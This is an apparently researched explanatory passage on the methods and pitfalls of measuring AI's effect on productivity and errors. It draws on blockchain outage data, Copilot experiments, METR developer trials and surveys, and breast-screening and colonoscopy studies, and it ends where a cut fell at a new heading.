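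The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Adding up the four days gives a loss of 0.33 + 0.18 + 0.34 − 0.23 = 0.62 of a normal day's publishing. An eight-hour outage could cause a loss that large if it covered most people's working hours and they could get little done without AI. The true effect seems more likely to be towards the smaller end of the margin of error.

Wu's results from Base, a second blockchain, are mixed. During OpenAI outages, the number of programs of all kinds that operators published directly fell to 76% of its usual level. On Ethereum, this broad group hardly changed, unlike the other groups. The number of new trading programs on Base did not fall during outages across all the AI companies, but two days after a long outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, 12% fewer operators published one.

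The blockchain also doesn't show who was using AI, or who switched to another company's model when theirs failed, so, as with the Italian ban, we can't divide the overall effect by the change in use to get the effect on users. Wu's study is reasonable evidence that some developers depend on AI to finish their work, but it doesn't measure how much more productive AI makes them.

Outages are not entirely random either. Companies left out the cause in 95% of their status reports, but where Wu found a stated cause, 19% of the failures came from too much demand. If services fail when developers are busiest, output on those days would have been unusually high without the outage, and a comparison with ordinary days will understate the loss. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* also reports that Claude's problems cluster around the release of new models. Developers may spend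 those days trying out the new model instead of finishing their projects, which would make the outage look more damaging than it was.

### A day without AI and a year with it

Even a perfectly random outage only lets us compare how people who are used to AI work on a day with it and a day without it. To measure the gain from AI, we would need to compare how they work with it to how they would be working if they had never had it.

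Suppose a developer opens 12 pull requests a month with AI and would open 10 if she had never had it, so her gain is 2. If she loses the tool for a month, her output may not return to 10. She may have learned from the AI, as the support agents seemed to have done when their tool failed, and still open 11. The drop during the outage would then understate her gain as 1. Or she may be out of practice, on a team that has planned its work around AI, and open only 9. The drop would then overstate her gain as 3.

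Short outages can also exaggerate losses because people postpone work. A developer who loses her coding assistant on Tuesday can hold meetings and review colleagues' code, then write her own code on Wednesday. Tuesday's records would show a large loss even if she finished the week on schedule. The rebound on day three in Wu's data may partly reflect postponed work. A study that stopped at the first day would have reported a loss of a third. But some work can't be postponed. An investor who misses the first hour after a company's announcement can't trade at the old price the next day.

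These differences also make it risky to compare events from different years. ChatGPT had been available to Italian developers for only four months when the ban began, so they had little time to forget skills or reorganise their work. By 2026, many developers had used AI for years. An outage might disrupt their work more than the ban disrupted the Italians' work, even if the gain from AI had stayed the same.

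### Free Copilot for leading maintainers

An eligibility rule can create a natural experiment that lasts much longer than an outage. Suppose a company scores developers and gives a tool free to those with 100 points or more. Developers with 101 points are probably much like those with 99, except that they get the tool free. A regression discontinuity design estimates how the outcome varies with the score on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump at the cut-off.

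As with an outage, the jump in output at the cut-off has to be divided by the jump in the share of people using the tool, because some people below the cut-off will pay for it and some above it won't use it. Suppose the share using it rises from 10% just below the cut-off to 50% just above it, and output rises by 2%. The effect of using the tool is again 2% ÷ 0.40 = 5%. This estimate applies to people who use the tool when it is free but wouldn't pay for it. They probably expect less from it than those who would pay, so the effect on paying customers could well be larger.

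Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used an eligibility rule in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*. GitHub had given leading maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, free access to Copilot. The researchers compared developers on either side of the eligibility threshold, using millions of records of their activity over two years. Access to Copilot led maintainers to shift their work towards coding and away from project management. They also worked more on their own and explored more new things. The changes were larger among developers of relatively low ability.

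This design is stronger than comparing people who chose Copilot with people who didn't, and two years is long enough for much of the novelty to wear off. But it depends on nothing else changing at the threshold. If the same developers also received other benefits or more attention from GitHub, these could have changed how they worked. People who know where a cut-off is can also try to get over it, in which case those just above it will be more determined than those just below.

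Some of the maintainers may have had Copilot before the free offer. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) describes a preview that began in June 2021. According to anecdotal evidence and interviews with Microsoft employees, the preview was open mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and to volunteers who maintained popular projects. If many people near the threshold joined it, the free offer would have changed their use less than it seems, and the estimate would be too small unless the researchers allowed for this.

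The result also covers an unusual group. Maintainers near the threshold run projects that other people depend on, and they have a lot of management work to cut back on, while a junior programmer at a company may have almost none. Copilot was also mainly an autocomplete tool at the time, so the finding may not apply to agents that do whole tasks.

A shift towards coding isn't necessarily a gain in output either. A maintainer who used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 10 on management could cut management to 5 hours and leave coding at 20. Coding would rise from 67% to 80% of her time without any extra code. Whether this is good for the project depends on what she stopped doing. If she had been answering newcomers' questions, they may now contribute less, and that loss won't show up in her record.

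### Why release dates make poor experiments

The release of a new model is hard to use as a natural experiment, even though the date is public and ordinary users don't choose it. Millions of people get the model at once, which leaves no group without it for comparison. A before-and-after comparison mixes the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed that month, including other companies' releases and people's excitement about trying something new.

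*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) compared activity before and after Copilot became free to all GitHub users, among developers who publicly said they had a disability. It found no significant difference in the size of the change between disability groups. This comparison could show whether one group gained more than another, but not whether Copilot helped them all. Some developers also may not have used Copilot after it became free.

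A release date is more useful when the new tool works for only some people. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compares software packages written in Python, which Copilot supported at launch, with packages in R, which it did not. Development and maintenance rose in Python relative to R. The parallel trends assumption is doubtful here, because much of the software for building AI is in Python, and the AI boom would have increased work on it even without Copilot.

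The researchers also moved the starting date to June 2021, when the preview began, and again found an increase in Python. This could mean early users were already benefiting. But the estimate would also be positive with either starting date if Python had been rising relative to R for other reasons.

Model releases can still help when a study already has a comparison group. Demirer and colleagues used them this way as one check on their GitHub estimates. Even then, researchers can use a release to measure only the difference between the new model's effect and the old one's. AI users at the company with the doubling target showed no extra gain after three releases, but AI may still have had an effect there, because the developers were already using earlier models.

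## Randomised trials and workers' own estimates

Researchers seldom know whose use of AI an outage or a ban changed. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who may use it, so trials are the obvious way to check observational estimates. But people still decide whether to take part, often choose which work to bring, and sometimes drop out. If those decisions depend on how much they expect AI to help, the trial has a selection problem too.

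### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of AI coding tools with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long since overtaken these, so the result is out of date, but the method is still worth understanding.

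Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Every developer worked under both conditions, so the faster developers could not all end up in the same group. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported how long each of the 246 tasks took.

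Developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, they would finish about 16% fewer tasks in the same number of hours. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for those forecasts doesn't bias the estimate because developers made them before the tasks were randomly assigned.

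The developers also defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so AI couldn't improve the result just by making code wordier or splitting one change into several. It can do so in a study that counts lines or pull requests. For each hour of forecast work, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI. A study that counted lines would probably have shown a large gain, even though the work took longer.

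Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it wrote. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. For instance, developers slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with. But the researchers did not assign familiarity at random, so this part of the analysis is observational even though it is part of a randomised trial, and they warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind. They also say the results are consistent with large gains for people who work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

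### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Part of the reason may be that each developer did a given task only once, so they had to imagine how the same task would have gone without AI. Some also found work with AI less effortful, and people may think easier work took less time, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

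Developers thought tasks took 20% less time with AI than without it, but they took 19% longer, a gap of 39 percentage points. Tasks with AI therefore took about one and a half times as long as developers thought (1.19 ÷ 0.80 = 1.49). This is strong evidence that workers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. It is much weaker evidence of how wrong their estimates usually are, since it comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

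### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
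|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% may reflect who took part in the second trial as well as any improvement in AI over those few months. Six of the original developers did not return, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the ten who did return may have been unusually willing to work without AI. The confidence intervals for both groups in the second trial also include zero.

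METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The main reason is that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. People who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial lost the developers who would probably have gained the most.

Developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI.

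Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose a developer has a short task and a long task in each condition. Without AI, the tasks would take her 2 and 10 hours. With AI, similar tasks take 1 and 5 hours, so AI halves the time. If she gives up on the long task she has to do without AI, the recorded average is 2 hours without AI and 3 hours with it, and AI appears to make her 50% slower. Adjusting for forecast length, as the first trial did, would correct this example, but it would not help with tasks that people abandon because they are harder than expected.

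Recording time had also become difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If someone runs two agents side by side for two hours and logs two hours for each task, the records show four hours of work instead of two. METR considers this less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but says the recorded times are unreliable for people who use several agents at once.

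Random assignment still makes the two conditions comparable for the tasks that developers submitted. But those tasks are no longer typical of the developers' work, and they become less typical as people come to depend on AI.

### How much the missing tasks could matter

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a developer's work would take 100 hours without AI. She submits tasks that make up 70 of those hours, and AI cuts the time they take by 4%. She holds back the other 30 hours' worth, on which AI cuts the time by 60%. A perfectly run trial of the tasks she submitted would find a saving of 4%, but the saving on all her work is

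0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 60% = 2.8% + 18% = 20.8%

If she held back only 10 hours' worth, the saving would be 9.6%. The estimated saving depends heavily on how much work is missing, which METR doesn't know. Its figure of 30–50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, and the share of work they held back could be much smaller. METR believes selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

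People prefer to use AI where it helps them, which biases observational and experimental estimates in opposite directions. In usage records, the people and tasks that suit AI best are overrepresented in the AI group, so AI usually looks better than it would be for everyone. In METR's second trial, the same preference kept those people and tasks out of the sample, which made AI look worse. A tool with an average effect of 20% could therefore produce an observational estimate of 40% and an experimental estimate of 4%.

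The 20.8% could itself be too high as a measure of what AI is worth. A developer who uses AI to do a 20-hour job in 2 hours saves 18 hours only if she would otherwise have done the job by hand. If she would otherwise have skipped it, she has spent 2 hours and gained whatever the result is worth to her.

No redesign removes all of these problems. METR could assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing, so that nobody had a reason to hold back particular tasks. But then even more people would refuse to join, and with fewer units to compare, the trial would need many more developers to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same fixed task. In one such experiment, AI sped developers up by 56% in writing a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues, who cite this result, point out that the task is unlike most programming and that the code is probably similar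 to code in AI models' training data. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI.

### Three companies that offered Copilot at random

Randomising people was easier when few developers had used AI. The three field experiments that Cui and colleagues analysed took place in 2022 and 2023, when GitHub Copilot offered only autocomplete. Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot and withheld it from the rest for several months. A third, unnamed company gave it to everyone but randomised the order in which teams got it, which is the safest form of staggered rollout.

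Even here, developers chose whether to take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by then Copilot was becoming well known, and developers in the control group were asking for it. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, and gave the control group access. The comparison was therefore most informative for only a couple of months.

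Because take-up was low, Cui and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument, as one would use an outage. They also calculated an observational estimate from the same companies' records, using difference-in-differences. The table gives both estimates for the number of pull requests, with 95% margins of error.

| | Developers | Experimental estimate | Observational estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
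| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% (±25) | +8% (±5) |
| Accenture | 320 | +18% (±37) | +53% (±19) |
| Third company | 3,054 | +54% (±84) | +2% (±5) |
| Combined | | +26% (±20) | +6% (±3) |

People usually quote the combined estimate of 26%, which has a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Microsoft's is the only individual result distinguishable from zero. Accenture also began another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a fall of 39%, with a margin of error of 72 points either way, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

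The two columns compare methods on the same tool in the same workplaces, which is rarely possible. The observational estimate, in the right-hand column, is higher than the experimental one at Accenture but lower at the other two companies. It would be higher at all three if selection always inflated observational estimates. The margins of the two estimates overlap at each company, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but there is no sign of a standard downward adjustment that would turn an observational figure into an experimental one.

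The gaps could also have causes other than selection. The experimental estimate covers people who took up Copilot because of the offer, while the observational one covers everyone who adopted it, including those who did so after the experiments ended. The observational estimate also comes from the standard two-way fixed-effects regression, which can underestimate an effect that grows over time. Cui and colleagues found hints that the gain grew, but the experimental data were too imprecise to confirm it.

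The observational column is far more precise, with a combined margin of error of 3 points against 20. But the margin of error covers only chance variation, not bias, and the observational figure has less protection against confounding. The margin alone is therefore not enough to judge which figure to trust.

### The same tool in the GitHub data

In their event study of GitHub developers, Demirer and colleagues found 36% more commits and 11% more pull requests 21–30 weeks after developers adopted Copilot's autocomplete. The field experiments estimated a smaller increase in commits (14%, with a margin of 20 points) and a larger one in pull requests (26%).

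The event study's 36% and the experiments' 26% therefore can't be compared directly, because the first measures commits and the second measures pull requests. For pull requests, the event study's estimate is 11%, which is within the experiments' margin of error. For commits, its estimate of 36% is just above the top of the experiments' range, though that estimate also has a margin of error. Both sets of results indicate that autocomplete raised output, but the experiments are too imprecise to show whether the event study's estimates of the size of the increase are correct.

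Studies often measure different outcomes. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically used only five. When a trial and an observational study disagree, they may have measured different things.

Even within one company, measures can move in opposite directions. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran 92% more builds (attempts to turn code into a working program), but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. The developers may have been doing more work, or they may have been accepting suggestions and running the code to see whether it worked. At Microsoft, the build success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved a slightly larger share of the code.

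### A trial among social scientists

By 2026, most of the people still available for a trial comparing AI with no AI had chosen not to use it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) describes a trial that began in March and recruited only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to its agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months.

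The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications. The pattern also resembles the one on GitHub, where agents increased the amount of code much more clearly than the number of releases.

Access to Claude Code increased AI use only modestly. In the group with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, against 35% of the control group. For data cleaning the figures were 34% and 25%, and for checking whether results were robust, 39% and 28%. The trial therefore compares two groups that both used AI, at rates around 10 percentage points apart. If AI raised a researcher's output of papers by 20%, a 10-point difference in use would raise the group's average by only 2%, which a trial of this size would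 be unlikely to detect. Finding no extra papers is thus weak evidence that agents don't help people produce them.

The same arithmetic gives an implausible answer for projects. Dividing 14% by 0.10 gives 140%, which would mean that the people whose use changed had more than doubled the number of projects they started. Free access may also have led people who already used AI for these tasks to use it more intensively, which a yes-or-no question about use would not detect.

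Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted agents on their own before the trial. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher for quality. The trial found no increase in papers among researchers randomly assigned an agent, so a good part of the adopters' lead would probably have existed without agents. However, the trial left out the people keenest on agents, who may also gain the most from them. Agents could therefore have raised the adopters' output without raising that of the trial's participants.

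Trials can also miss harms that appear after the task is done. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those with AI assistance scored lower on a test of their understanding. The exception was people who asked AI for explanations instead of handing it the work. If participants chose how to use AI, this exception is another observational comparison inside a trial, because people who ask for explanations might have learned more anyway.

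### Asking workers about speed and value

A survey costs little to run, and it can include people who refuse to work without AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

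Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 30 hours on her usual analysis, which goes no faster than before, and 10 hours building interactive charts that would have taken 50 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she is twice as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her project as 12 hours of analysis, she has produced the value of 42 hours of analysis in 40 hours, a gain of 5%.

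METR thinks value is closer to what matters for the pace of AI research, and suspects that people tend to answer in terms of speed whatever they are asked. It recommends that AI companies ask about value when they survey their staff.

The survey's median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025, put it at 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The recalled gain contrasts with the result of METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025 and found that developers took longer with AI while believing they were faster. This doesn't prove that the survey's figure is wrong, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed.

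Two features of the survey suggest that the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire. METR's employees, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but the employees may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

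METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work for only one of the seven, and suspected that even this person's gain was more in quantity than in value.

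The answers were broadly consistent with one another, which rules out pure guesswork but not a shared error, since someone who overestimates AI's help will tend to do so on every question. Two questions that METR had designed to give equivalent answers also produced noticeably different ones. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which fits with a large perceived benefit. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employees don't receive the full value of what they produce and partly because the question was hypothetical.

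There is no reliable way to correct such figures. If respondents overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.49 as the developers in the first trial, a reported threefold speedup would be about twofold. But METR knows of no other study that has both surveyed people and measured the same outcome for them in a field experiment, and nobody has shown that the error stays the same as tools improve. The survey respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, which may have made them better judges of its effect on their speed, or just more used to it.

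## Error rates in medicine and software

Faster work is worth less if it contains more errors, so claims about output often come with claims about errors. Error rates are hard to interpret because people choose which cases to use AI on, and those cases may be easier or harder than the rest. AI also changes both how many errors people make and how many they find.

The number of errors on record depends on both:

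**recorded errors = errors made × share of errors found**

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 code changes a team makes contain a bug, and reviewers find 40% of them, so the team records 40 bugs. It then adopts an AI coding assistant, which cuts the number of buggy changes to 80, and an AI reviewer, which finds 70% of the bugs, so the team now records 56. Because of this effect, called detection bias, recorded bugs have risen by 40% although the true number has fallen by 20%.

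Counts are just as hard to interpret in cancer screening, where a higher count looks like success because doctors found more cancers. Nobody knows how many cancers there were to find, or how many of them would have caused harm.

### Choosing which mammograms to read with AI

Researchers have studied AI in breast screening in both randomized trials and observational studies. The largest observational study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's images separately. For each examination, they could choose their usual software or an AI viewer made by Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist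 used the AI viewer.

The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious.

Radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. The examinations most likely to show cancer therefore tended to be in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while still collecting data and had to change their analysis plan.

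To see how much damage this can do, suppose some radiologists read 2,000 examinations and AI makes no difference to what they find.

| | Read with AI | Read without AI | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Not tagged | 400 | 600 | 15 |

Doctors find 6 cancers in 1,200 examinations with AI (5 per 1,000) and 9 in 800 without it (11.25 per 1,000). AI seems to make them miss more than half the cancers they would otherwise find.

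Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting, which weights each examination by the chance that a similar one would be in the other group. In the example, radiologists used AI on 80% of tagged examinations, so a tagged examination gets a weight of 0.2 if they used AI and 0.8 if they didn't. An untagged examination gets a weight of 0.6 if they used AI and 0.4 if they didn't. Each group then has a weighted total of 160 tagged and 240 untagged examinations, and the detection rate is 9 per 1,000 in both.

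In PRAIM, the weights depended on the tag and on which radiologists had read the examination. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI received little weight, so the results mainly describe radiologists who used it for some examinations and not for others.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
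| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection, possibly because of the tag. Among untagged examinations, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 12.5 without it.

The tag can't explain the change in recalls. Among the same untagged examinations, radiologists recalled 92 women per 1,000 with AI and 70 without it. The adjusted figures must differ mainly because of the weighting by radiologist, and presumably those who used AI most tended to recall more women anyway. So the finding that AI caused no extra recalls depends heavily on the statistical model, while the gain in detection appears with or without the model.

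The safety-net alerts provide a separate check on the gain in detection. They led radiologists to change their minds about 204 women who turned out to have cancer, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

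The normal tags may also have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with the AI viewer and 0.23 without it. These rates are unadjusted and based on only 20 and 25 cancers, but they are what we'd expect if people look less carefully at images marked as normal. Even if the whole difference were real, it would mean about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

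Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect. They estimated an effect of 0.8%, with a margin of error from −10% to +12%. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias about half the size of the reported gain.

### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, so nobody could steer the easier examinations towards AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterwards.

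The table combines their results with the screening detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

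PRAIM and MASAI both found that AI helps radiologists find more cancers without a clear rise in false alarms. Detection was 18% higher with AI in PRAIM and 29% higher in MASAI, and the margins of error overlap. MASAI's result on false alarms is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a model of which radiologists chose AI.

The agreement doesn't prove that PRAIM's adjustment worked, because the studies tested different ways of using AI. Two radiologists read every examination in PRAIM, whereas MASAI used AI to assign each examination to one radiologist or two, which cut the reading workload by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with two other prospective studies and reports a gain of 13%, with a margin from −17% to +55%, but advises against using this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

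### Why finding more cancers may not help patients

Women in MASAI were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, counting both screening and interval cancers. Without AI, the extra 1.2 would probably have gone undetected at least until the next screening. Some would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any harm. Detecting those is called overdiagnosis, and treating them would burden patients without helping them.

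A rise in sensitivity doesn't show which of these happened. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening and afterwards. Suppose AI had raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 while interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%, so about two thirds of the reported rise would have occurred even if all the extra cancers had been harmless.

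Interval cancers are better evidence of benefit because screening failed to catch them in time. They were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a margin of error from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

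PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, and its other results give some reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be chance. Among invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found more of the least aggressive grade and fewer of the most aggressive. Better detection can't explain the drop in the most aggressive grade, which may be due to chance or a remaining difference between the groups.

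In MASAI, sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. AI may still have found more in-situ cancers. They seldom cause symptoms, so few are diagnosed between screenings and counted as missed, which leaves sensitivity little room to rise.

Studies that only measure detection can't show whether the extra cancers AI finds are dangerous or harmless, even if studies from several countries agree. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI-assisted reading. Later screening rounds would be more informative. If AI only finds dangerous cancers sooner, women in the AI group should have correspondingly fewer cancers in the next round, especially advanced ones, but if it mostly finds harmless ones, their total across rounds will stay higher than the other group's.

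### Whether AI makes doctors worse without it

The comparisons so far have assumed that AI doesn't affect how doctors work when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

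The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI made the endoscopists worse at finding adenomas on their own, an effect known as deskilling. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part for them. This shift could be harmless while the tool is on, but patients would still be worse off when it is off.

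The fall could also have other causes, such as a change in the patients. Those seen after AI arrived were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. These differences don't explain the fall, because the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% before adjustment and by 31% after adjustment for factors including age and sex. But the centres had no recorded reason for 37% of the colonoscopies, and detection depends heavily on the reason. In a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in 30% of those who came because of symptoms.

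The endoscopists also became busier. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. The real rise was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

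The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got AI, so it can't separate AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between autumn and winter. Including a few similar centres without AI would have allowed a difference-in-differences estimate.

The fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, which the researchers told The Hospitalist they had not expected. Chance alone can produce this pattern, as it can when customer support agents are ranked by their past results. The differences between centres are therefore weak evidence of deskilling, though chance doesn't explain the average fall across all four.

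Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

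Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it. For the experienced group, the odds were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is some evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one, but the studies counted different things. Any loss in Poland may have involved mostly small adenomas, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. The less experienced Norwegians had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some deskilling. This study also had no comparison group.

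In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper controls. They also point out that deskilling could distort randomised trials. A review of 20 trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had lowered those doctors' detection rate without it by 6 points, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be about 2 points. That is an extreme case, but random assignment wouldn't prevent the distortion, because the same doctors work with and without AI.

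### Judging errors from clinical notes

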